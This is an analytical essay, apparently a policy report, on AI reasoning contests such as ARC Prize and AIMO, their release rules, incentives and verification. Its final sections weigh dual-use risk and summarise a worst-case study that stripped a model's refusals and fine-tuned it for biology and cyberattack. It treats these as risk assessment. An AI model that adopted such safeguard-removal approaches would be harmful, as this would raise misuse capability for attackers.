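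The organisers plan a workshop on the challenge for 11 December 2026. Ishraq and colleagues report modest early results. They trained probes to estimate how long a reasoning model would work on a problem, used this as a measure of difficulty, and predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. On hidden validation cases, this method was right in 10 of 14 cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same verdict for a given model, whatever the problem, was right in 9 and 12 cases respectively.

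Margins of one and two cases are too small to establish much. The team had also used earlier submissions to work out how many of each model's hidden cases were robust, and both methods relied on that information. On 34 published cases, the probes got 28 right and the fixed verdicts got 18. A method that used only the length of the problem's text got 24. But the team had already used these 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust, so they are not an independent test.

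The pattern reversed on MATH, an older collection of competition problems, where answers to harder problems were more often robust. The team thinks this happened mainly because the easy problems more often received one damaging type of change. The team also tested whether a model used the information the probe had found. Pushing the model's internal state in the "harder" or "easier" direction changed the probe's later readings, but the model reasoned for just as long. A stronger push might have had an effect, but this one gave no sign that the probe had found a cause of the model's behaviour.

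The labels may also measure something different from what their names suggest. Whenever two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 of 20 pairs). Robustness in this sample therefore seems to depend much more on the problem than on the model, so the labels would do little to help someone choose between models. In a sample of seven Olympiad problems, the impossible versions decided the label more often than any other change. A model that overlooks a contradiction has a weakness, but it may still have solved the original problem by sound reasoning.

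So far, the scoring has also made little use of what AIMO entrants built. The models in the small track are Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a small DeepSeek model, and the main track adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download these models without AIMO's help. Ishraq and colleagues could not load gpt-oss-120b in the organisers' published software, although the organisers state that it fits. The team therefore used fixed verdicts for that model's cases, which made up 11 of the 21 in the main track, and did not examine its internals.

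Open code helped Ishraq and colleagues correct one of the organisers' results. The organisers had reported 58% accuracy for a simple probe, where guessing would give 50%. The team found that this figure came from testing many layers and reporting the best one. When they chose the layer on separate data, accuracy fell to 55%.

### Testing an unreleased model

Organisers can sometimes test a model independently without its being published, by giving it unpublished problems and grading its answers. AIMO and OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 with o3-preview, an unreleased reasoning model. On 50 hidden problems it scored 43, 46 and 47 as OpenAI gave it more computing power. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, describes a similar test on linguistics puzzles. The official jury of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad graded models' solutions to unseen problems, and one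 frontier model did as well as a human gold medallist.

The o3-preview experiment showed that OpenAI had a model that could solve most problems at this level. The problems were secret, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. NVIDIA's winning entry scored 34 out of 50 in that year's contest. If we treat the two results as independent samples, even o3-preview's lowest score is a little over two standard errors above NVIDIA's, and its highest is more than three above.

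The experiment gives weaker evidence that extra computing power helped. The score rose by four problems between the lowest and highest settings. Even if the highest setting solved everything the lowest did plus those four, chance alone would favor it on all four one time in sixteen, as often as four coin tosses all land heads. The one-problem difference between scores of 46 and 47 is no evidence that extra computing power helped.

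Computing power also complicates the comparison with open entries. NVIDIA's system had four modest GPUs and an average of six minutes per problem, while o3-preview ran on OpenAI's own machines without those limits. The gap between their scores therefore reflects both model quality and computation, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. Outsiders can run NVIDIA's published system on better chips with more time, but only OpenAI could run o3-preview under the contest's limits. This makes it hard to judge how far behind open models were. Frieder (2025), AIMO's manager, argued in *AIMO Remarks* that they were rapidly closing the gap on tasks where researchers agree on what to measure.

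Outsiders also could not tell from the scores what data OpenAI had used for training, how the system chose between candidate answers, or whether the model would fail on reworded problems. More queries could have answered the last question, but only while OpenAI provided access. Testing a hosted model also reveals the test problems to the company that runs it, which is why ARC Prize calls its verification set "semi-private" and expects to replace it eventually.

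The objection therefore holds for scores, since an organiser that only wants to know how many problems a system can solve does not need the system to be public. It is less convincing for explanations, because ARC Prize could not have retrained HRM with a different architecture if it had only been able to query the system. But the people who do such work could receive the weights and code privately, so the need for full access does not by itself justify publishing a system to everyone.

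### Checking a proof without the model

Mathematical proofs are an especially clear example of output that people can check without understanding the system that produced it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of papers at 722. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company also provided versions of many proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. It estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the model, but it was working to release it "responsibly".

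Outsiders can verify the results without the model. Anyone can run the Lean proofs through the checker, and if it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. A mathematician who understands the theorem still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a commentary on an earlier set of results, made this point while noting that those results looked good so far.

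OpenAI said that most of the math results it posted came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Nobody can confirm this from the proofs, because a proof doesn't show how much help the model had, so mathematicians asked for the model and the prompts. With the model and the original prompts, outsiders could run it again and count how often it succeeded.

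In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made the broader complaint that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or the model's architecture, training or failure rate. He argued that without this information, nobody could tell whether the model was a step towards general intelligence or worked only in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

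Different kinds of access would settle different parts of this complaint. OpenAI's statistics on attempted problems give some indication of the model's failure rate, although outsiders have to trust the company's count. Outsiders could test whether the model is also good at other subjects with query access alone. They would need details of its training to find out why it is good at mathematics, and the weights would be only a partial substitute.

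OpenAI had a reason to hesitate over wider access. Two weeks earlier, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it said that mathematical discoveries could have many applications and that it was still working out how to deploy such abilities more broadly. Publishing the proofs let mathematicians use and check the discoveries in the meantime.

### Who examines published systems

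Publishing a system lets outsiders examine it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Several outsiders examined HRM, probably because its claims were surprising and posts about it had received millions of views. It was also small enough to study cheaply. ARC Prize's run on the 100 hidden tasks cost about $150. *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a personal blog post, describes another independent run of the published model, which took about an hour per benchmark. That run matched Sapient's result on ARC-AGI-1 but solved none of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where Sapient had reported 5%.

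Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied HRM's internal workings. They found that it could fail on a puzzle with only one unknown cell. HRM's design assumes that the model settles into a fixed point, a state that further steps leave unchanged. Ren and Liu traced the failure to violations of that assumption. They also found that the model's answers did not improve evenly from step to step, contrary to the idea of gradual refinement.

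Contest entries rarely get this much attention from people with no connection to the contest. Most scrutiny comes from organisers, who have to verify the results, and from entrants such as Nitarach, who ran one AIMO system 21 times. Both groups know the systems well but have a stake in the contest or in their own methods. AIMO has tried to reach a wider group. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* announced an event in July 2026 at which prize winners would present their work to researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

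The pool of potential examiners is small. More than 4,000 teams entered the third AIMO contest, but the organisers of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* expected 20 to 40 strong submissions and made a backup plan in case fewer than three teams took part. Their caution was reasonable, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that only three teams entered a similar contest the year before.

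Money is part of the reason. AIMO's 2026 prizes came to more than $2 million, while the organisers of the interpretability contest were hoping to find a sponsor for a $500 award in each track. Examining a large model also takes expensive chips, so the interpretability contest's organisers offered to lend them. Ai2 (2026) is using $152 million from NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation to build shared computing facilities for research on fully open models. Contest organisers can require publication at almost no cost, but they will usually need separate funding if they want independent researchers to study the winning systems.

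## How the requirement changes who competes and what they build

Under a release requirement, a winning team gets money and recognition in exchange for revealing how its system works. Some teams lose almost nothing by doing this, but others would lose their main asset. The rule can therefore affect who enters, who enters but refuses to publish, and what the remaining teams choose to build.

### An entrant's choice

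A team that knows it has won should publish its method if the value of winning, *V*, which includes prize money and publicity, exceeds the value of keeping the method secret, *S*. If it has to publish before it learns its final score, it gives up *S* for certain but wins only with probability *q*, so it should publish only if *qV* > *S*. For example, a team that values a win at $40,000 and its secret at $25,000 would publish if it knew it had won. With a 40% chance of winning, it would expect only $16,000 from publishing and should keep the secret. This calculation omits the credit a losing team can earn for published work, which makes publishing somewhat more attractive.

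*S* depends mostly on how the team makes money. Academics have to publish anyway, and good public code can help a hobbyist get a job. A company that sells chips may gain when other people adopt a method that runs on them. A start-up whose investors have paid for the method has much more to lose, and a company that sells access to its models would be giving away its product. *S* also falls over time, because a secret is worth less once someone else has published the same method.

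If this account is right, individuals, academics and chip makers will enter and publish, funded start-ups will sometimes enter and then withhold their work, and companies that sell leading models will stay away. ARC Prize has held a contest with a release requirement in each of the last three years, so its record is a reasonable test of these predictions.

### 2024: the top team keeps its method

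The 2024 contest used ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but did not publish its system. According to ARC Prize (2024), this made it ineligible, and the first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and published their system. MindsAI's lead was about two of the 100 tasks in the private test, too few to show that it had the better system.

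ARC Prize explained that its incentives for open-sourcing were "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups, and gave MindsAI as the example. This is the organiser's account, not the team's, but it fits the model. Teams still saw their final scores before deciding whether to publish, and MindsAI evidently valued keeping its solution secret more than a guaranteed reward. Because nobody won the Grand Prize in 2024, the team gave up only $25,000 and some publicity.

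ARC Prize also knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their plans in order to work on the puzzles, and it had heard from several large corporate laboratories with internal projects. If some of them did well but didn't publish, the prize was too small to persuade them to release their work. Others may have had nothing good enough to publish.

Other researchers probably lost little from MindsAI's refusal. The ARChitects relied on test-time training, which means training a model further on a puzzle's example grids before solving it. A paper on the same technique won second place in the contest's paper prize. MindsAI's entry the following year also used test-time training. If its 2024 system did too, others had already published the main idea.

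Some people published their code even when there was no prize to win. In 2024, ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard, with no prizes, where entrants could use commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing power as in the prize competition. Jeremy Berman led it with 53.6% and published the code.

### 2025: a chip maker wins

In 2025 ARC Prize moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and made teams publish before they learned their private scores. By the formula above, this should have made publication less attractive. Yet MindsAI returned, came third with 12.64%, and published its code and a paper. Perhaps *S* had fallen, since test-time training was no longer a secret. The team's circumstances may also have changed.

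NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, won with a score of 24.03%. They had fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters, small enough for the contest's hardware. A good public system shows off NVIDIA's chips and engineers, which is a more likely motive for the company than the $25,000 prize. NVIDIA also released its AIMO entry, which fits the same motive.

NVARC also depended on what others had published. According to ARC Prize's technical report, it built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and added a lot of synthetic training data. It also used components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million parameters that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had developed from Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Sapient published its model in June, and the idea reached the winning entry about five months later.

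The ARChitects switched to a different type of language model but kept the data pipeline from their earlier system, and they finished second with 16.53%. NVIDIA's team beat them with an improved version of the ARChitects' own 2024 design. Other researchers benefited, but a team that expects rivals to beat it with its own design has a reason to hold back its best idea.

Building on published work did not always help. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending three months extending SOAR, a published method in which a language model learns from its own attempts to write puzzle-solving programs. SOAR's paper won second prize among the 2025 papers, but the extended version scored 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2.

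### 2026: four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December, according to the news site Paktechstan. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test and shared the $150,000 bonus for reaching that target. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. On ARC-AGI-3, the new test of small games with unstated rules, Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and Chen came second. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

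Publishing paid much better than before. The first prize for ARC-AGI-2 had risen from $25,000 to $75,000, and there was a Grand Prize of $275,000. Under an early version of the rules, the Grand Prize was to go to the team with the top score. The later version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, offers it for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six equally weighted criteria. This gives teams a reason to explain their code as well as upload it. The team also had to publish all its materials within a week of the deadline. The winner was again Chen, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's prizes totaled about $450,000.

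The number of teams rose from 1,455 in 2025 to 8,466 across the two 2026 contests, and the number of papers rose from 90 to 708. The release requirement doesn't deter most people. The growth is weaker evidence about the effect of prize money. Some teams entered both contests and were probably counted twice, and AI coding tools have made an entry much easier to write.

Tufa Labs, a private laboratory in Zurich, has repeatedly published its contest systems, which fits poorly with the prediction about start-ups. Either it sees little value in keeping these particular methods secret, or it gains more from the publicity than MindsAI expected to in 2024.

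### Where the 2026 methods came from

If the release requirement speeds up progress, later entrants should be using earlier winners' work. NVARC did so in 2025, but the evidence for 2026 is more mixed.

The clearest case of reuse is in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger. Their puzzle solver, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn each example's input grid into its output. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. On the contest's machines it got through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which left almost all of the time limit for NVARC's published system. Together the two systems scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03% in the 2025 final, but the leaderboard uses a different set of 120 tasks,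 so the gain is only approximate.

Other cases are harder to classify. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains on each puzzle's examples and then scores possible answers on several transformed copies of the puzzle, such as rotations. The ARChitects had already published similar techniques, but the two groups may have developed theirs independently.

The methods at the top of the table look quite different from those of the earlier winners. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the running ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The system may be related to Chen's, since Frieder manages AIMO, whose interpretability contest the Fields Model Initiative runs. It uses an open-weight Qwen model as a coding agent that writes and tests programs to solve the puzzles. The paper's abstract credits the score to many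 complementary choices and names no earlier ARC winner. The main components it borrows, the language model and the software that runs it, come from outside the contest.

Better base models probably explain most of the rise from 24% to 91%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models the organisers have tested, lists the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026. That is more than three times the winning score of 2025, without any help from a contest team. Entrants could not win just by uploading such a model, because it had to fit on four modest GPUs and finish within twelve hours, but they started the year with far better base models than NVARC had.

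These gains support part of the case for openness, because contest teams could not have made them offline if nobody had released strong models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models for their own reasons, so little of the credit belongs to ARC Prize's rule.

Published contest work may also have reached the base models through their training data. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour codes correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, and concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material. If that material included winners' code and explanations, publishing them helped train the models that later solved the test and made the scores a poorer measure of how well a model handles new puzzles. Outsiders cannot tell how large either effect was, because Google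 does not publish its training data.

### Prizes for publishing early

ARC Prize introduced mid-contest prizes so that rivals could use one another's work before the contest ended. Under the rules in its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the three best published systems won $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 on 30 June and again on 30 September. Final entries were due on 2 November, so rivals had four months to build on the first group of systems but only about one month to build on the second.

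Entrants did reuse existing work in the first round, though mostly the organisers' own. The second- and third-placed entries both started from a template from ARC Prize and replaced its OpenAI model with one of Google's Gemma models. The third-placed entry added ways to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had all of these switched off. ARC Prize urged other entrants to copy the template or one of the winning entries and improve on it.

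Tufa Labs won that round, and its history suggests that a team can publish early without losing its lead. Its system StochasticGoose came first with 12.58% in a month-long trial of the games in 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Jack Cole, a co-author of MindsAI's 2025 paper, advised the team, which published the code. StochasticGoose tried large numbers of actions and concentrated on those that changed the picture. The team told the interviewer Tim Scarfe that this approach failed once the organisers began to score how few actions a system needed. Anyone who had copied the code would have had the same problem. Tufa Labs published a new system, The Duck, in June 2026 and still won the final contest. This is only one case, but the experience of building a system may help a team more than the published code helps its rivals.

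Early prizes also give teams a reason to publish less than their best work. ARC Prize offered $700,000 for the first ARC-AGI-3 system to score 100%. A team that publishes in June gains up to $25,000, but a rival might use its work to reach 100% first. If publishing lowers the team's chance of winning the $700,000 by more than about 3.6 percentage points, it loses more than it gains on average. A team that thinks it is close to 100% should therefore skip the early prize, even though its methods would be among the most useful to others. Early prizes work better when everyone is far from the target. Nobody claimed the $700,000 in 2026, and it carries over to the next contest.

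### Open entries against closed systems

The table compares each contest's winner with the best result that ARC Prize had recorded outside the contest at the time. The comparison is rough because the outside systems were tested on a different set of hidden tasks and most had far more computing power.

| Contest | Winning open entry | Best result outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects, 53.5% | Berman, using a commercial model, 53.6% |
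| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.03% | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro, 54% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Chen, 91.25% | GPT-6.2, 95.8% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, 72.56% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% or 70.3%, depending on the scaffold |

In 2025 the closed systems were far ahead but cost far more to run. Poetiq, a company that had built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro, spent about $31 on each task, while NVARC spent 20 cents. By the end of 2026 the gap on ARC-AGI-2 had shrunk to less than five points. With 120 tasks in each test, that gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

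On ARC-AGI-3, the size of the gap depends on the scaffold around the closed model. ARC Prize tests every company's models in a standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It also reports scores with a "Provider Adapter", which uses the company's own features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The scaffold also changes which model ranks first, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%.

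The second score exists because OpenAI complained about the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official scaffold. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the earliest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

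ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. A common scaffold prevents a company from winning through special engineering for the test, but it can handicap a model that works best with features the scaffold lacks.

The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of about $19,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with the adapter it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Memory between moves mattered more than how long the model thought about each one. However, the adapter cannot fully explain the score, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar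 settings, and that was on the public games.

A team using an open-weight model controls all the software, so it does not need a company's permission to save the model's reasoning. Frieder's system, for example, keeps its working state between moves and writes what it has learned to files. The adapter score is therefore the better comparison for contest entries. Tufa Labs was about 27 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on that score, though it was two points ahead on the standard one.

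Some teams have published scaffolds that run on closed models. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% in ARC Prize's table. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. However, the team used the public games, and when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the score. Still, much of what makes these systems work can be public while the model stays private, although ARC Prize's offline rule excludes them from the contest.

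### Would the leading laboratories enter anyway?

The companies with the strongest models have not won any of these prizes, as the price model predicts. But the release requirement is only one of the obstacles. The offline rule would require a company to upload its model's weights to Kaggle, and the limit on computing power would probably still exclude its best model. The leading laboratories might therefore stay away even if ARC Prize dropped the release requirement alone.

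These rules do not exclude the laboratories completely. OpenAI could enter with gpt-oss-120b, which it has already released and which ARC Prize used in its template. But it has little reason to, because it can get most of the publicity without competing. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were all citing ARC results when they launched models. For these companies, *V* is little more than the prize money. Only a very large prize would change their minds, and organizers who want their entries would do better to stop giving them recognition without requiring them to compete.

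AIxCC is a partial comparison. It let teams use commercial models online and did not require those models to be published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took part, but only by supplying models for other teams' systems.

It is also hard to tell how much the requirement contributed to progress on ARC, because there was no matching contest without it. The closest comparison is with closed systems, whose scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54% to 95.8% between the 2025 and 2026 results, while the winning open entry's score rose from 24% to 91%. Companies that did not have to publish also made rapid progress. The open entries gained more points, but they started lower and had new open-weight models to build on.

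Researchers could better estimate how much the new base models contributed by putting a 2026 model into NVARC's published 2025 system and running it under the 2026 limits. A score close to Chen's would mean that most of the improvement came from the new models. A much lower score would mean that the contestants' methods contributed more, and comparing their code could then show which of those methods came from earlier winners.

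## Dual use: could a system built to win a reasoning contest do harm?

Most people who write a puzzle-solving program want a good score and nothing else. Critics of release requirements worry about what the same program could do for someone with other aims. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the case against publishing a dual-use contest system rests on five premises:

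1. The winning system has a general ability, such as writing and debugging programs, and not only a knack for the contest's own tasks.
2. That ability helps with a harmful task, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon.
3. Publication gives the system to people who would use it for that task.
4. The developer's safeguards do not survive publication.
5. The expected harm outweighs the benefit of publishing.

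If all five hold, an organiser should not make publication a condition of the prize.

If premise 1 or premise 2 is false for an entry, it poses no danger of this kind, even without its safeguards. Premise 4 matters only if the safeguards were preventing something. Premises 3 and 5 depend largely on what people can already download, so a system could have a dangerous ability, lose every safeguard and still add little to the danger.

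### Small networks that solve grids

Premise 1 is false for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the seven-million-parameter network that NVARC drew on in 2025. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for TRM. The network takes in coloured grids and produces another grid. It learned from puzzles rather than ordinary text, so it cannot answer a question about a virus or write code, and it has no way to operate a computer.

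Someone could train TRM's design on different data. Its code would save them some work, but any dangerous knowledge would have to come from the new data. In this respect, TRM is about as hazardous as any other published neural network design.

Ideas from puzzle solvers sometimes have other uses. Case and Danger, whose AlexNot solves grid puzzles without a neural network, also present a version that recovers differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. But finding such equations is very different from helping someone attack a hospital's network. Case and Danger point out that people can read every step of the program's reasoning, which makes an unexpected ability easier to notice.

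Narrow systems are still improving. In ARC Prize's 2026 results, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score in 2025, although the tasks were different. But it is far below the scores of the 2026 winners, so a team that wants to compete with them has good reason to start from a much more general model.

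### A general-purpose model inside a contest entry

The coding agent that Frieder describes uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model that Alibaba released in August 2026. LLM Reference's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in a lookup table for short runs of tokens, which add up to the 176 billion that Frieder reports. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer holds many small sub-networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Only about six billion parameters are active for each token, so the model is fast for its size, but the computer still has to store the rest.

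At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model's 176 billion parameters would take up about 352 gigabytes, but the contest's four L4 GPUs hold only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the model further to recover accuracy lost in the compression. The system also keeps part of the model's record of earlier tokens in the computer's ordinary memory, which leaves room on the GPUs for several agents to work at once.

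The agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, which lets a model edit files and run commands. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can still use when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. The system doesn't train on the test games. However, one of the submissions selected for each contest used weights that Frieder had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

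Very little of this is specific to grids or games. With different instructions and files, the same setup is an ordinary coding agent. Featherless AI's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* (2026) recommends the underlying model for agentic coding, long office tasks and image work, and NVIDIA points developers to recipes for training it further. Premise 1 is therefore true of the base model and very probably of the contest entry.

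In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) compressed the same model by cutting it from 512 experts per layer to 384 and then to 296. They found that the experts most useful for coding differed substantially from those the model used most on ARC puzzles, so a team that kept only the puzzle experts could lose much of the model's other knowledge. But choosing experts by how often the model used them on puzzles also reduced its accuracy on the puzzles, so Nguyen and Trinh kept some that were useful for writing programs. Contestants whose methods depend on code therefore have a strong reason to preserve coding ability, which a misuser would also want.

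The contest teams also got very different results from the same model. Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67% on ARC-AGI-2, about 30 points below Frieder. On ARC-AGI-3, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53 for a system that also used Flash-Next, against Frieder's 75.56. Both systems ran offline on one GPU for up to nine hours. A published entry can therefore be far more capable than the model it started from, at least on the contest's tasks. Some of the gain must be specific to puzzles, such as knowing how to check a program against example grids, but better note-keeping and training on long agent sessions could help with almost any task.

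ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. When it announced the 2026 results, it said that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on the same abilities. An organiser that believes this cannot easily argue that the winning systems are safe because they only play games. The better a contest measures general ability, the more likely premise 1 is to hold for the winner.

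### Does reasoning training carry over to harmful tasks?

A general ability might still be useless for causing harm. The best-studied version of premise 2 is that training a model on mathematics, code or puzzles also makes it better at other things.

Training a model on one kind of reasoning task sometimes improves its performance on others. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that researchers trained on logic puzzles, with no mathematics after pre-training. The share of hard Olympiad-style problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved performance in algebra by 21.8%, and training on algorithmic tasks improved it by 29.1%.

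Because the model had 32 attempts, the first result may overstate how much its reliability improved. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 32 attempts, raising *p* from 1% to 2% raises that probability from about 28% to 48%. The increase in *p* would be a small improvement for a student sitting an exam, but it could be a large one for somebody who can check every attempt privately and use the one that works.

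In other experiments, the benefit depended on the subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics. Its science scores rose somewhat after training in other subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless the training covered those subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found much the same pattern. Training in other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science but helped little with logic, simulation and tables. The paper suggests that this is because pre-training data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and RL in almost any subject helps models use what they learned from it.

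If that explanation is right, Premise 2 is more plausible for cyberattack than for biology. Cyberattack is closer to the subjects that benefit from puzzle training, because an attacker has to read and write code. Puzzle training cannot teach a model facts about pathogens that it never read, although it might help the model reason with facts it did read. This comparison is an inference from ordinary coding and science tests, since none of these experiments had the model attack a computer or plan work with a pathogen.

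The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) comes closer. It describes a security model whose RL training mixed cybersecurity, instruction-following and mathematics. Its scores rose by 5.8 percentage points on a test of matching software flaws to their underlying causes, and by 9.7 points on identifying attack techniques from written descriptions. The report attributes part of the benefit to mathematics, but the size of that part is unknown without a comparison model trained on everything except the mathematics. The tests also measure defensive security work, so a model could become better at naming an attack technique without becoming better at carrying it out.

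Researchers have not settled how far training a model in one subject carries over to others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects, describes the extent of transfer as "actively debated". *Breaking Barriers* (2025) criticised work on general knowledge for staying within question answering and not trying fundamentally different kinds of task.

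To test premise 2 directly, researchers could take two copies of one model, give only one the contest training, remove the refusals from both, and set them the same hazardous tasks under safe conditions. If the contest-trained copy did no better, the training would have added nothing to the danger, although the original model might still be dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a related experiment before it released gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Nitarach later used in the AIMO contest. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They argued that developers had usually tested whether an open model refused unsafe requests, and that this shows little about what the model could do after a determined attacker altered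 it.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to train it for each kind of harm. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and let it search the web. The altered model beat the experts' baseline of about 20% on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, a proprietary OpenAI model, on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did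 about as well as o3 on average.

The researchers call most of these tests "benign proxies". They measure knowledge and troubleshooting skills that someone making a weapon would need, but they don't show whether a novice with the model could succeed in a laboratory. The experts' advantage in debugging procedures is somewhat reassuring, since real experiments go wrong in ways that a written answer does not cover.

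For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The altered model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. A harder test used five simulated networks, where a model had to chain several steps together. Without hints, all the models scored zero.

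The researchers tried other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of open-source code could make that many attempts, but one on a live network probably could not, because hundreds of failures would be hard to hide.

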